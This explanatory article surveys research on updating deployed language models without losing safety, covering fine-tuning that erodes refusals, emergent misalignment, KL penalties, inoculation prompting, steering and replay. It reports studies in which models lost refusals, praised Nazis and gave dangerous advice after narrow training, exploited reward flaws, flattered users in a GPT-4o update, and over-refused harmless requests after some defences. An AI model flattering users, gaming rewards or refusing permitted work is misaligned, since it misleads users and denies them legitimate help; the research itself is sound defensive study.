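# Adapting deployed AI models through small, targeted updates without losing safety

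## What it means to update a deployed model safely

A deployed AI model is one that people already use. An update is any change its developer makes to the model or to the components that steer it, such as the system prompt (the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation). Most updates have a narrow purpose. A targeted update should change behaviour only on a stated set of inputs, called its scope. In practice, updates also affect behaviour outside their scope, and behaviour that was acceptable can become unacceptable, which engineers call a regression. An update is safe if it makes the intended improvement and the model still meets its safety specification, a measurable requirement such as a limit on how often it complies with harmful requests.

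### Why models change after release

A model's training data goes out of date. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a chatbot model released on 1 September 2026, the model's knowledge stops in June, so from the first day users could ask about events it had not learned about. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) lists shifting inputs, newly discovered vulnerabilities and new regulation as the reasons why driving, medical and financial systems need regular updates. Organisations also adapt general models to their own fields and tasks, as *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) notes.

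Companies update deployed models at very different rates. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates in roughly a year to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Cursor, which makes a code editor, releases a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

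The cautious course would be to retrain the whole model after each change and test everything again. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that full re-testing often takes too much computation or time, or needs data that the developer no longer has. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts one run of GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks rather than safety, at up to $2,829 for a frontier model. At Cursor's fastest pace of one release every five hours, one such run per release would come to about $5 million a year. Time is probably the harder limit. Nobody can repeat Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 every five hours, because they covered 16 policy areas in seven languages, with experts reading transcripts and outside firms attacking the model.

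### Weights, policies and forgetting

A neural network turns an input into an output by means of a large set of numbers, its weights. Take a toy spam filter with one weight per word. Raising the weight on "invoice" sends more fraudulent bills to the spam folder, and more honest bills with them. A language model shares its weights among its tasks in a similar way, only with billions of weights and no labels on them. If θ stands for all the weights together and u for the change, an update is

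θ' = θ + u.

In the spam filter u is zero everywhere except at one word.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, for instance, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned two open language models on code generation, German summaries and science questions, with 5,000 examples of each.

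Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by restricting the form of u. The developer freezes a weight matrix W, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product to get W' = W + BA. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16, the rank that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used, adjusts 131,072, or 0.8% of that. The developer can also store the adapter separately and remove it later. Training few numbers does not guarantee a small effect, because BA can alter every entry of W. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado warn that LoRA does not guarantee that safety behaviour survives.

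In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from rewards rather than worked answers. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s, and training raises the probability of actions that earn more reward. For Cursor's model, the state is roughly the user's request and the code so far. The actions include editing a file, running a terminal command and asking the user a question, and the reward comes largely from how users respond. A badly specified reward produces bad updates. Jackson and colleagues at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid tool command. Because discarded examples carried no penalty, training pushed the model to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

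KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)].

Suppose the old model refuses a certain request 90% of the time and the updated model refuses it 50% of the time. The divergence of the new behaviour from the old is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 with natural logarithms. Identical behaviour would give zero. The measure is not symmetric, and swapping old and new gives 0.37. Developers usually average the divergence over many prompts, which can hide large changes on a few of them. If one prompt in a thousand changes as much as this one and the rest don't change, the average is about 0.0005.

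Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier learned behaviour when a network trains on something new. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues illustrate it with a small network that learns to classify clusters of points, two clusters at a time. After ordinary training on the later pairs, the network no longer classifies the earlier ones correctly. This can happen even when the new data doesn't contradict the old, because nothing in ordinary training on the new pairs holds the old boundaries in place.

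Any remedy faces what researchers call the stability–plasticity dilemma. With the update u = 0, the model forgets nothing but also learns nothing new. Unrestricted training lets it learn the new task as well as it can, but may overwrite anything it learned before. Every method for safe updates falls somewhere between these two extremes.

### The problem over a series of updates

Start from weights θ₀ and apply updates u₁, u₂, …, u_k in turn, so that θ_t = θ_{t−1} + u_t. At each step t the developer wants to

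minimise L_t(θ_t) subject to φ_j(θ_t) ≤ δ_j for every requirement j.

Here L_t is the error on the new target, φ_j is a measurement such as the rate of harmful compliance, and δ_j is the maximum allowed value of φ_j. The list of requirements can grow, because once an update has repaired a fault, every later update must keep it repaired. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues turn the condition into a formal definition, which must hold whatever data the next update uses.

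The ceiling on harmful compliance has to stay fixed across updates. If a developer compares each version only with the previous one and tolerates a rise of one percentage point each time, 20 updates can all pass and leave the rate of harmful compliance 20 points higher than at the start.

An update's effect on safety can depend on the updates that came before it, so a developer can't measure each effect once and add them up. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on their three tasks in all six possible orders. When the science questions came first, training on them raised the share of harmful test requests the model complied with from 5.8% to 10.4%, an increase of 4.6 points. When they came last, the increase was 13 points in one order and 22 in the other. Some stages lowered harmful compliance. In one sequence on Mistral-7B, another open model, the last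 stage reduced it from 72.9% to 57.9%, still above the 52.1% at which the model began.

Methods also differ in what they protect. Some protect safety while the model learns a task. For example, a bank that trains an assistant on its own paperwork wants it to keep refusing harmful requests. Others protect general ability while the model learns safety, so that a model trained to refuse weapons requests stays as good at chemistry homework. Still others protect earlier updates from later ones. For example, if a March update fixes a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals), the fix should still work after a June update adds a language.

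Success at one of these aims is weak evidence of success at the others. Continual learning, the study of training one model on a series of tasks, has mostly tried to preserve performance on earlier tasks, and *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* notes that its methods do not aim at alignment. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) applied several of those methods to safety and found that they preserved it in three small models, each trained on a downstream task. Developers still have to measure safety separately, because task scores may not reveal differences in it. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, Mistral-7B's average code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 under all four training methods, but its average rate of harmful compliance ranged from 1.0% to 69.6%.

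### Attack success rate and over-refusal

Two measures recur in work on language models:

attack success rate (ASR) = harmful test requests with which the model complies ÷ all harmful test requests

over-refusal rate = harmless test requests that the model refuses ÷ all harmless test requests

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado computed attack success rate (ASR) on 240 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful prompts, with a second model judging each answer. They measured over-refusal on 500 prompts from OR-Bench-hard, a set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. A typical request of this type would ask how to kill a frozen computer process.

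*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) points out that a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. Some published defences come close to this. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed stored refusals and harmless answers into each stage of training, a technique called replay, Mistral-7B's ASR fell from 52.1% to 1.0%, but its over-refusal rate rose from 13.0% to 66.4%.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a thesis on a system that answers questions about building rules, gives an even starker example. It measures the attack success rate (ASR), which is how often planted false documents lead the system to a wrong answer. Using all the defences together reduced the ASR to zero, but the system then answered only 20% of queries. A single defence that kept the false documents out of the search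 results left an ASR of 2.3%, with every query answered. Comparing the two by ASR alone would favour the first, even though it is the worse system because it leaves most queries unanswered. The thesis recommends publishing the share of queries answered alongside the ASR, which takes almost no extra work.

Over-refusal is just as misleading when reported without attack success rate (ASR). After ordinary fine-tuning with no protection, Llama-3-8B's over-refusal rate fell from 72.4% to 11.1% on average, while its ASR rose from 5.8% to 38.3%. The over-refusal figures alone would make this look like a large improvement.

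Rates from different sources are seldom comparable. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) counts partial refusals as over-refusals, which a stricter definition would exclude, and it finds higher rates on prompts with alarming words than on ordinary user queries. Rates also depend on the configuration. Anthropic reports that, without a system prompt, the share of harmful requests that received a harmless response fell from 96.94% for Claude Fable 5 to 94.67% for Fable 5.1, so failures rose from about 3% to 5%. Over-refusal was practically zero for both. With the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer service, the two models scored 99.54% and 99.53%. Anthropic grades strictly, and many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but gave procedural detail. Even so, whether Fable 5.1 regressed depends on which configuration the specification covers.

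### The update cycle

Updating a deployed model safely is a cycle of finding a fault, setting the scope of the update, making it, testing it, releasing it, and rolling it back if it does harm. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows most of these steps. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, monitoring and user feedback had shown that the model now flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Developers find faults like these through monitoring and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, while update algorithms contribute little to finding them.

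Setting the scope of an update means deciding which inputs should get different behaviour. This is fairly easy for a wrong fact but hard for flattery, which can turn up in a conversation about anything. Methods that edit one fact or behaviour at a time depend most on setting the scope. Some methods enforce the scope while the model runs, using a detector that switches the intervention on. In one test in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, the detector fired on every jailbroken harmful prompt and on none of 100 harmless ones, so the over-refusal rate of the language model RWKV-6 stayed at 32.0%. A developer may also deliberately set the scope too wide. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the company tuned Fable 5's safeguards to catch some harmless requests. The safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions.

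Most of the algorithms are used in the step of making the update. Replay adds examples of the old behaviour to the new training data. Projection and related methods restrict the directions in which the weights can move, and editing methods calculate a change to a few chosen matrices. In reinforcement learning, limits on each training step, often stated in KL divergence, keep the new policy near the old one. Prompts and steering methods don't change θ, which makes them quick. OpenAI's first repair, late on Sunday night, was a new system prompt. Anthropic likewise dealt with most of the regressions it found in Fable 5's conversations about suicide and self-harm by revising a system prompt.

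Testing compares the candidate with the specification. Certified regions can replace some of this testing. These are sets of weights for which someone has proved, before the update, that every member meets the specification. Outside these regions, tests catch only what somebody thought to measure. OpenAI's automated evaluations of the April update and a trial with a small number of users both looked good. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery and released the update. It had also tested many of the update's ingredients separately, and each had looked beneficial. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the reward signal that had limited flattery.

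The rollback to the previous version began on Monday and took about 24 hours. Withdrawing a prompt or a detachable adapter should be simpler. Agents that keep their own notes are harder to roll back. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as weights plus memory, tools and workflows, any of which can change through the agent's own experience. Restoring the old weights does not remove the memories or procedures that the faulty version wrote. Chen and colleagues surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on how to repair what later develops from a bad update.

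## How a narrow update changes behaviour elsewhere

Training a model on harmless examples can make it comply with more harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed this for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open Llama-2-7b-Chat. They fine-tuned both models for a single pass on Alpaca and on Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. They sent the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score each reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5. After training on Alpaca, the share of replies with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2, and the increases were somewhat smaller after training on Dolly.

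In every run on harmless data, safety weakened more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other kinds, so an overall rate understates the loss in those areas. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally increased the damage. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes: the model forgets its safety training, or training it to be helpful works against training it to refuse. Later researchers have tried to identify the cause more precisely.

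### A few bad examples, or any examples

One explanation is that a minority of the training examples make the model less safe. The training algorithm uses each example's gradient to change the weights so that the model's error on that example falls. If the same change also makes refusals less likely, the example conflicts with safety, even though its text is harmless. If this explanation is right, a developer could find the conflicting examples and leave them out.

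*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* supports a version of this, based on gradient size. Its experiments trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 3,000 of Dolly's 15,000 examples, chosen in different ways. ASR rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the largest-gradient examples, 12.7% with randomly chosen examples and 5.8% with examples near the median gradient size. Many of the large-gradient examples were short-answer questions, where the dataset's reply is brief and the aligned model would have written a long one. A mismatch in format can apparently make a model refuse less often. The evidence that these gradients point away from safety is weaker, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41 in the final layers.

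Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested whether leaving out training examples that conflict with safety is enough to preserve it. They used three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: Meta's release, and two with extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. They trained each version on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety, once for each of two published measures of conflict. The attack success rate (ASR) ended between 52.7% and 70.6% in these six runs, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% after training on random examples. Under one of the measures, the version with the most safety training did worse with low-conflict examples than with random ones (70.6% against 63.4%). Conflict seems to affect how bad the damage is, but a model can lose most of its refusals even when the examples conflict little with safety.

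The two results are probably compatible. Guo and colleagues used training steps two and a half times as large and made five passes through the data instead of three. Their models lost far more safety from 100 examples than the other group's models lost from 3,000, although the two groups used different test requests. It may be that lighter training preserves most refusals, so the choice of examples matters a great deal, while heavier training removes them with almost any data.

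### Where refusal breaks

Guo and colleagues argue that harmless training leaves the model's internal representation of harm in place but disrupts the link from that representation to a refusal. They call this link routing.

They began by measuring how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. For an aligned model with weights θ and a small update u, the change in its outputs on harmful prompts is approximately

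KL(π_θ ‖ π_{θ+u}) ≈ ½ uᵀF u.

To estimate the Fisher information matrix F, they took 100 harmful prompts with refusals as the target answers, computed the gradient g of each refusal's log-probability, and averaged the products g gᵀ. The largest eigenvalue of F measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to a parameter change in the worst direction. If this eigenvalue grows a hundredfold, a step of the same size in that direction changes the outputs a hundred times as much, measured by KL divergence. For comparison, they repeated the measurement with 100 science questions and their correct answers.

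Before the extra safety training, a single direction in each weight matrix accounted for an average of 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for science. Safety training then reduced the sensitivity for refusals roughly a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, it rose again in the last layers. In one matrix of the final layer, sensitivity rose by a factor of 11.2 for refusals and 1.2 for science.

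These measurements are more useful for locating a change than for explaining it. Training on 100 examples broke the safety-trained model, even though its low sensitivity should have protected it. Some of the later rise in sensitivity may also have resulted from the damage, because the gradient of a refusal's log-probability tends to grow when the model stops giving that refusal.

Guo and colleagues then used the logit lens, which decodes each intermediate layer of the model as if it were the last. At every layer they compared the strongest refusal word with the strongest compliance word. In the fine-tuned model the refusal signal still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and ended higher. This is their most direct evidence that the model still represents something about harmful requests that favours refusing.

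They then copied internal states from the safe model into the damaged one, one layer at a time. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. This is weak evidence about where the damage started, because the model computes its next word directly from that state, so copying it would restore most of the preference in any case. Swaps at earlier layers restored less, which is a more useful finding.

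Finally, they tried to repair the damage. Ten safety examples brought ASR back to 0% in models trained on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough for models trained on 5,000. Starting each reply with "I'm sorry" cut ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of Llama and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another, without changing the weights. Ten examples seem too few to teach a model from scratch what counts as harmful, so some of that knowledge must have survived. The apology result is weaker evidence, because a reply that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal whatever the request. The repaired models also kept most of their scores on general-knowledge tests, but those tests don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests.

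Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild compared with the loss of safety. That fits Qwen2.5-7B, whose score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 74.3% to 69.7% while its ASR rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Llama's MMLU score fell further, from 68.6% to 55.0%. Low-rank adapters, which restrict the form of the update, delayed the damage to safety but didn't prevent it. With an adapter, the released Llama model had an ASR of 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000.

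### Emergent misalignment

Losing refusals is a fairly limited failure, because the user still has to ask for something harmful. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also starts to behave badly when asked ordinary questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats emergent misalignment and the loss of refusals as related but distinct, and measures them separately.

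Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original dataset, in which users ask for help with Python code and the assistant supplies code with security holes that they didn't request and aren't warned about. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 trained on this data praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

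Control experiments show that the effect depends on both the insecure code and how it is presented. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the insecure code and, separately, on a matched set of secure code. They then asked general questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and counted an answer as misaligned if a second model rated it coherent but badly aligned. The rate was 4.0% after insecure code, 1.3% after secure code and 0.1% before training. Datasets of subtly bad advice had much larger effects: 25.3% after legal advice, 19.8% after medical advice and 26.3% after security advice, while none of their controls exceeded 0.4%. In the original work, Betley and colleagues found no emergent misalignment when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for teaching purposes.

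The effect also occurs in large models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Training data that looks harmless can also cause the effect. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced some emergent misalignment by training GPT-4.1 to prefer unpopular art and music, such as solos on an out-of-tune recorder. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, produced it by removing refusals in a single domain, which a developer might do to make a model less cautious.

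The effect's existence is more certain than its size. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a case where a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but most of this apparent recovery depended on the length of the answers. With answers of equal length, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

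A model trained only to write bad code can learn to behave badly in general. Kaczér and colleagues summarise an explanation from Anna Soligo and colleagues, who found that a model can learn the narrow behaviour alone but that the broad version is easier to reach. The broad version takes a smaller change to the weights and gives a more stable solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) add independent evidence. They tested 29 schedules for changing the step size during training, on one model and one dataset, hoping that one would settle on a narrow solution. None fit the training data equally well while producing less misalignment elsewhere. Ordinary training will therefore probably not find the narrow solution by luck, so the developer has to add something that favours it.

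### Keeping the lesson narrow during training

A direct way to do this is to charge the model for changing its behaviour where it shouldn't. The training objective becomes

L(θ) = error on the new examples + λ · average of KL between the updated and the old model on a set of prompts,

where λ sets the price. Much depends on which prompts go into the average. Kaczér and colleagues used the training examples themselves, so the penalty worked against the lesson as well as its side effects. When they tried to teach a model arithmetic in which the operators had swapped meanings, ordinary training reached 30% to 38% correct and training with the penalty reached 0% to 1%. The penalty did no harm in a more realistic task, answering questions about texts in Faroese.

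Computing the penalty outside the scope avoids that conflict. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) penalises changes to a reference persona, which is the model's behaviour in a context other than the one used for training. In a reinforcement learning experiment, models given ordinary training exploited flaws in the reward in 42% to 55% of cases. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2% under every system prompt tested, and the models kept their accuracy gains.

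Developers may have to apply a KL penalty permanently. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo's group found that a little further training without it was enough for the misalignment to spread. If several developers update a model in turn, one who leaves out the penalty could undo what the others achieved by using it.

Inoculation prompting changes the training data instead of the objective. The developer adds a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, trains as usual, and removes the prompt before release. In an example from Tan and colleagues, a model trained on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters picks up both habits. If every training example includes the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the released model answers in English but still often uses capitals. They also found that training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" sharply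 reduced emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code, reward hacking or odd artistic tastes.

Their explanation is that the prompt makes the bad answers unsurprising. If the prompt says the model is evil, insecure code is already a likely output, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. The prompt has to describe the trait, since a similar placebo prompt that mentioned writing code but not errors did not help. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that a prompt's effect on the model before training predicts how well it will work, so a developer can compare candidate prompts without training on each one. They also found that prompts sometimes pushed a trait below its starting level.

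Preventative steering applies a similar idea to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while reading and writing. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2025. The developer collects answers written under an "evil" prompt and under a helpful one, and subtracts the average activations of the second set from those of the first. The result is a persona vector e for that trait. During training the developer adds it to the activations h at a chosen layer,

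h' = h + αe,

and removes it before release. Since the vector already supplies the trait, training doesn't need to build it into the weights.

Kaczér and colleagues compared these methods on the four bad-advice and bad-code datasets, and the figures below are averages over all four. A good method lowers misalignment on general questions but leaves the narrow behaviour intact, because that behaviour stands in here for whatever an update is meant to teach.

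| Training method | 7B model: general questions | 7B model: narrow task | 32B model: general questions | 32B model: narrow task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 18.8% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 44.4% |
| KL penalty on the training data | 1.6% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 18.7% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 4.5% | 31.7% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 0.6% | 13.1% |

Steering suppressed the broad effect best, but in the larger model it also removed most of the narrow behaviour. The inoculation prompt preserved more of the narrow behaviour but did little to suppress the broad effect in the smaller model. Tan and colleagues had found the narrow behaviour intact after inoculation in GPT-4.1, so whether inoculation weakens it may depend on the model. Mixing a few carefully chosen harmless examples into the training data, a form of replay, preserved more of the narrow behaviour than any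 of these methods, and Kaczér and colleagues rated it best overall. Each figure comes from a single training run per dataset.

Steering seriously interfered with reinforcement learning. On school maths problems, a small Qwen model improved from 66% to 91% correct with ordinary training, but stayed at 66% with weak steering and fell to 38% with strong steering. This is probably because the model has to learn from its own attempts, and the steering vector makes those attempts worse. The inoculation prompt did no harm in the same test.

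Steering can also have side effects. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, steered against hallucination while training three models on answers full of invented facts. In Qwen2.5-7B the method barely worked, with the trait still at 77% at the strongest setting, yet the attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 72.3% to 4.4%. Much of that drop may come from restoring refusals that training on the invented facts had apparently weakened. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects that varied with the model and the test. In Llama-3.1-8B, the HarmBench attack success rate rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance on another set of unsafe prompts fell. General-knowledge scores hardly changed.

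### What decides the scope

The training examples show what the model should do on certain inputs, but not where that behaviour should stop. Zhao and colleagues studied what determines where it stops by training 120 models to show a habit under one system prompt and testing them under others. One habit, mentioning goblins, came from a case at OpenAI, where training had rewarded creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona and goblins then appeared in conversations where they didn't belong.

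Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while those learned under prompts that made the model behave less like its usual self tended to stay narrow. The distance between the model's prompted and usual behaviour, measured in its activations before training, correlated with how narrow the habit remained (0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B). A developer can therefore measure this distance before making the update. These results also suggest that a plain, default system prompt, which many developers would choose without much thought, is a poor choice for an update that should stay narrow.

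How broadly an update changes a model's behaviour can also depend on earlier updates. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to answer ordinary web text under a "playful" prompt just as it did with no prompt. This step involved no flattery. They then trained the model to flatter users under the playful prompt. Flattery was 5.6 points more common under that prompt than under others, compared with 26.0 points when they skipped the first step. The same flattery training therefore had a broader effect on the model that had gone through the first step.

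Testing with ordinary questions won't reliably reveal the scope either. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, at most 0.4% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. The rate was 25.0% when a system prompt told the model to format its answers as Python strings. With the same prompt, it was still 22.3% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code. Training on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 harmless conversations left the same weakness. GPT-4.1 also misbehaved when test questions mentioned education, after it was trained on examples where the user requests insecure code for teaching purposes. Those examples were the control in the original work, where they had appeared safe.

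Inoculated models also have hidden triggers. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling the inoculation prompt, even those with the opposite meaning, could bring the bad behaviour back. Training on answers the model had written itself, or including written reasoning in the training data, generally reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the strongest triggers produce activations close to those of the inoculation prompt, and that this similarity predicts the triggers better than their wording does. Developers can therefore use activations to search for triggers they would not have thought of.

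A developer therefore has to write down the scope separately from the training data and test the model both inside and outside it. The most informative tests outside the scope are harmless requests that share some surface feature with the training examples. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* likewise finds that misalignment appears more readily when test prompts are structured like the training prompts. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, 20% of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients and the rest was safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

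## Replaying old behaviour while training on new tasks

Ordinary training does nothing to protect behaviour that the new data leaves out. With replay, the developer keeps examples of some of that behaviour in a small store of prompts with acceptable answers, called a buffer, and includes them in the training data for every update. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, note that a network trained on all its tasks together does not forget, because training can look for weights that suit every task at once. They considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks because the store has to grow with each one. Safety is an easier case because one collection of refusals and harmless answers can serve every update, at least until an update repairs a new fault that later updates must not undo.

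### The buffer and the loss

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado built their buffer from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts with suitable answers. They kept 350 harmful prompts that the original model refused and 150 harmless prompts that it answered. At every stage they shuffled all 500 into the 5,000 new task examples, so about one in eleven training examples came from the buffer.

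Their training objective has three parts:

L = CE(task answers) + β · CE(stored answers) + α · MSE(new logits, old logits).

CE stands for cross-entropy, the usual training error for language models, which is small when the model gives the target answer a high probability. Logits are the raw scores a model gives to every possible next word or word fragment before it converts them into probabilities. MSE is the average squared difference between the logits of the model in training and those of the original model on the same stored text. Training one model to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation, and the model that supplies the outputs is the teacher. The two coefficients define four methods:

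| Method | β | α | Use of the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-only training | 0 | 0 | None |
| Experience replay (ER) | 1 | 0 | Teaches the stored answers |
| Dark experience replay (DER) | 0 | 1 | Keeps the logits near the teacher's |
| DER++ | 1 | 1 | Both |

If the original model refuses a request 60% of the time, ER pushes the probability of the stored refusal towards 100%, while DER penalises any move away from 60%. The DER term is zero when the first update begins, because the model is still identical to the original. It affects training only once the new task has moved the weights, whereas ER affects training from the first step.

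Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) introduced DER and DER++ for image classifiers in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*. They matched logits because converting them into probabilities loses information. They also argued that a full set of scores is a richer target than a bare label, since it shows, for example, that handwritten 2s look like 3s. They filled the buffer during training, using a sampling rule that gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in it, and stored the logits the model produced at the time. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado instead took all the logits from the original model and used them at all three stages. This seems the better choice for safety, because a fixed teacher cannot drift along with the model being trained.

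### Elastic weight consolidation

Some developers can't keep old data, for legal reasons or because they never had it. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed, needs the old data only once, to measure how much each weight matters to the old task. After that it penalises changes to the important weights:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, Fᵢ is its importance and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The paper compares the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value and is stiffer for weights that matter more. With λ = 1, moving a weight of importance 10 by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the loss, while moving a weight of importance 0.1 by the same amount adds 0.0005. Training on the new task can therefore change the second weight almost freely.

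The importance values are the diagonal entries of the Fisher information matrix, the measure of sensitivity described earlier. The formula comes from Bayes' rule, with what the old data implies about the weights serving as the starting assumption for the new task. EWC approximates that assumption with a bell curve centred on the old weights. The approximation is accurate only near those weights, and using just the diagonal leaves out the effects of changing several weights together. For a third task, the developer adds another penalty and can merge the two into one, because the sum of two quadratic penalties is also quadratic.

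Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on an agent that learned ten Atari games in turn. Human-level play earned one point per game, which was the maximum. With ordinary training, the agent's total never exceeded one point. With EWC, it learned to play several games, although it also had a short-term replay buffer for each game. Buzzega and colleagues later found that their own replay methods did much better than a version of EWC on image tasks. They suggest that estimates of each weight's importance made during an early task become unreliable as the weights change.

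EWC has done poorly at preserving refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* treated safety training as the old task and then trained Llama-2-7B on school maths. The attack success rate (ASR) was 66.0% with no protection, 44.8% with EWC and 0.5% with DER. EWC did better on a coding task, where the ASR was 8.7% against 46.4% with no protection, but the share of programming problems the model solved fell from 20.7% to 8.5%. A larger λ might have saved more refusals after the maths training, but the coding result suggests the model would then have learned less. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, which trained models on a series of tasks, EWC lowered the ASR from 36.7% to 17.4% for Qwen2.5-7B but only from 44.2% to 40.2% for Llama-3.1-8B.

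### Three tasks in six orders

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran the most informative experiment on replay over a series of updates. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on their three tasks (code, German summaries and science questions), merging each adapter into the model before starting the next task. They ran task-only training and DER++ in all six task orders, and ER and DER in three.

Task-only training raised ASR in every task order. Averaged over the six orders, Mistral's ASR rose from 52.1% to 68.7% and Llama's from 5.8% to 33.5%. Final ASR ranged from 57.9% to 76.2% for Mistral and from 19.6% to 52.1% for Llama, and was highest for both when the science questions came last. ASR also rose when the models trained on only one kind of task. Three successive batches of code, with a third as much data in total, raised it by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama.

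The table compares the methods after the last task, averaged over the three task orders they all share. XSTest and OR-Bench-hard are both sets of harmless prompts that look dangerous, and their figures are over-refusal rates.

| Training | Mistral: ASR | Mistral: OR-Bench-hard | Mistral: XSTest | Llama: ASR | Llama: OR-Bench-hard | Llama: XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 72.4% | 4.8% |
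| Task-only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| ER | 1.0% | 66.4% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 77.2% | 24.9% |
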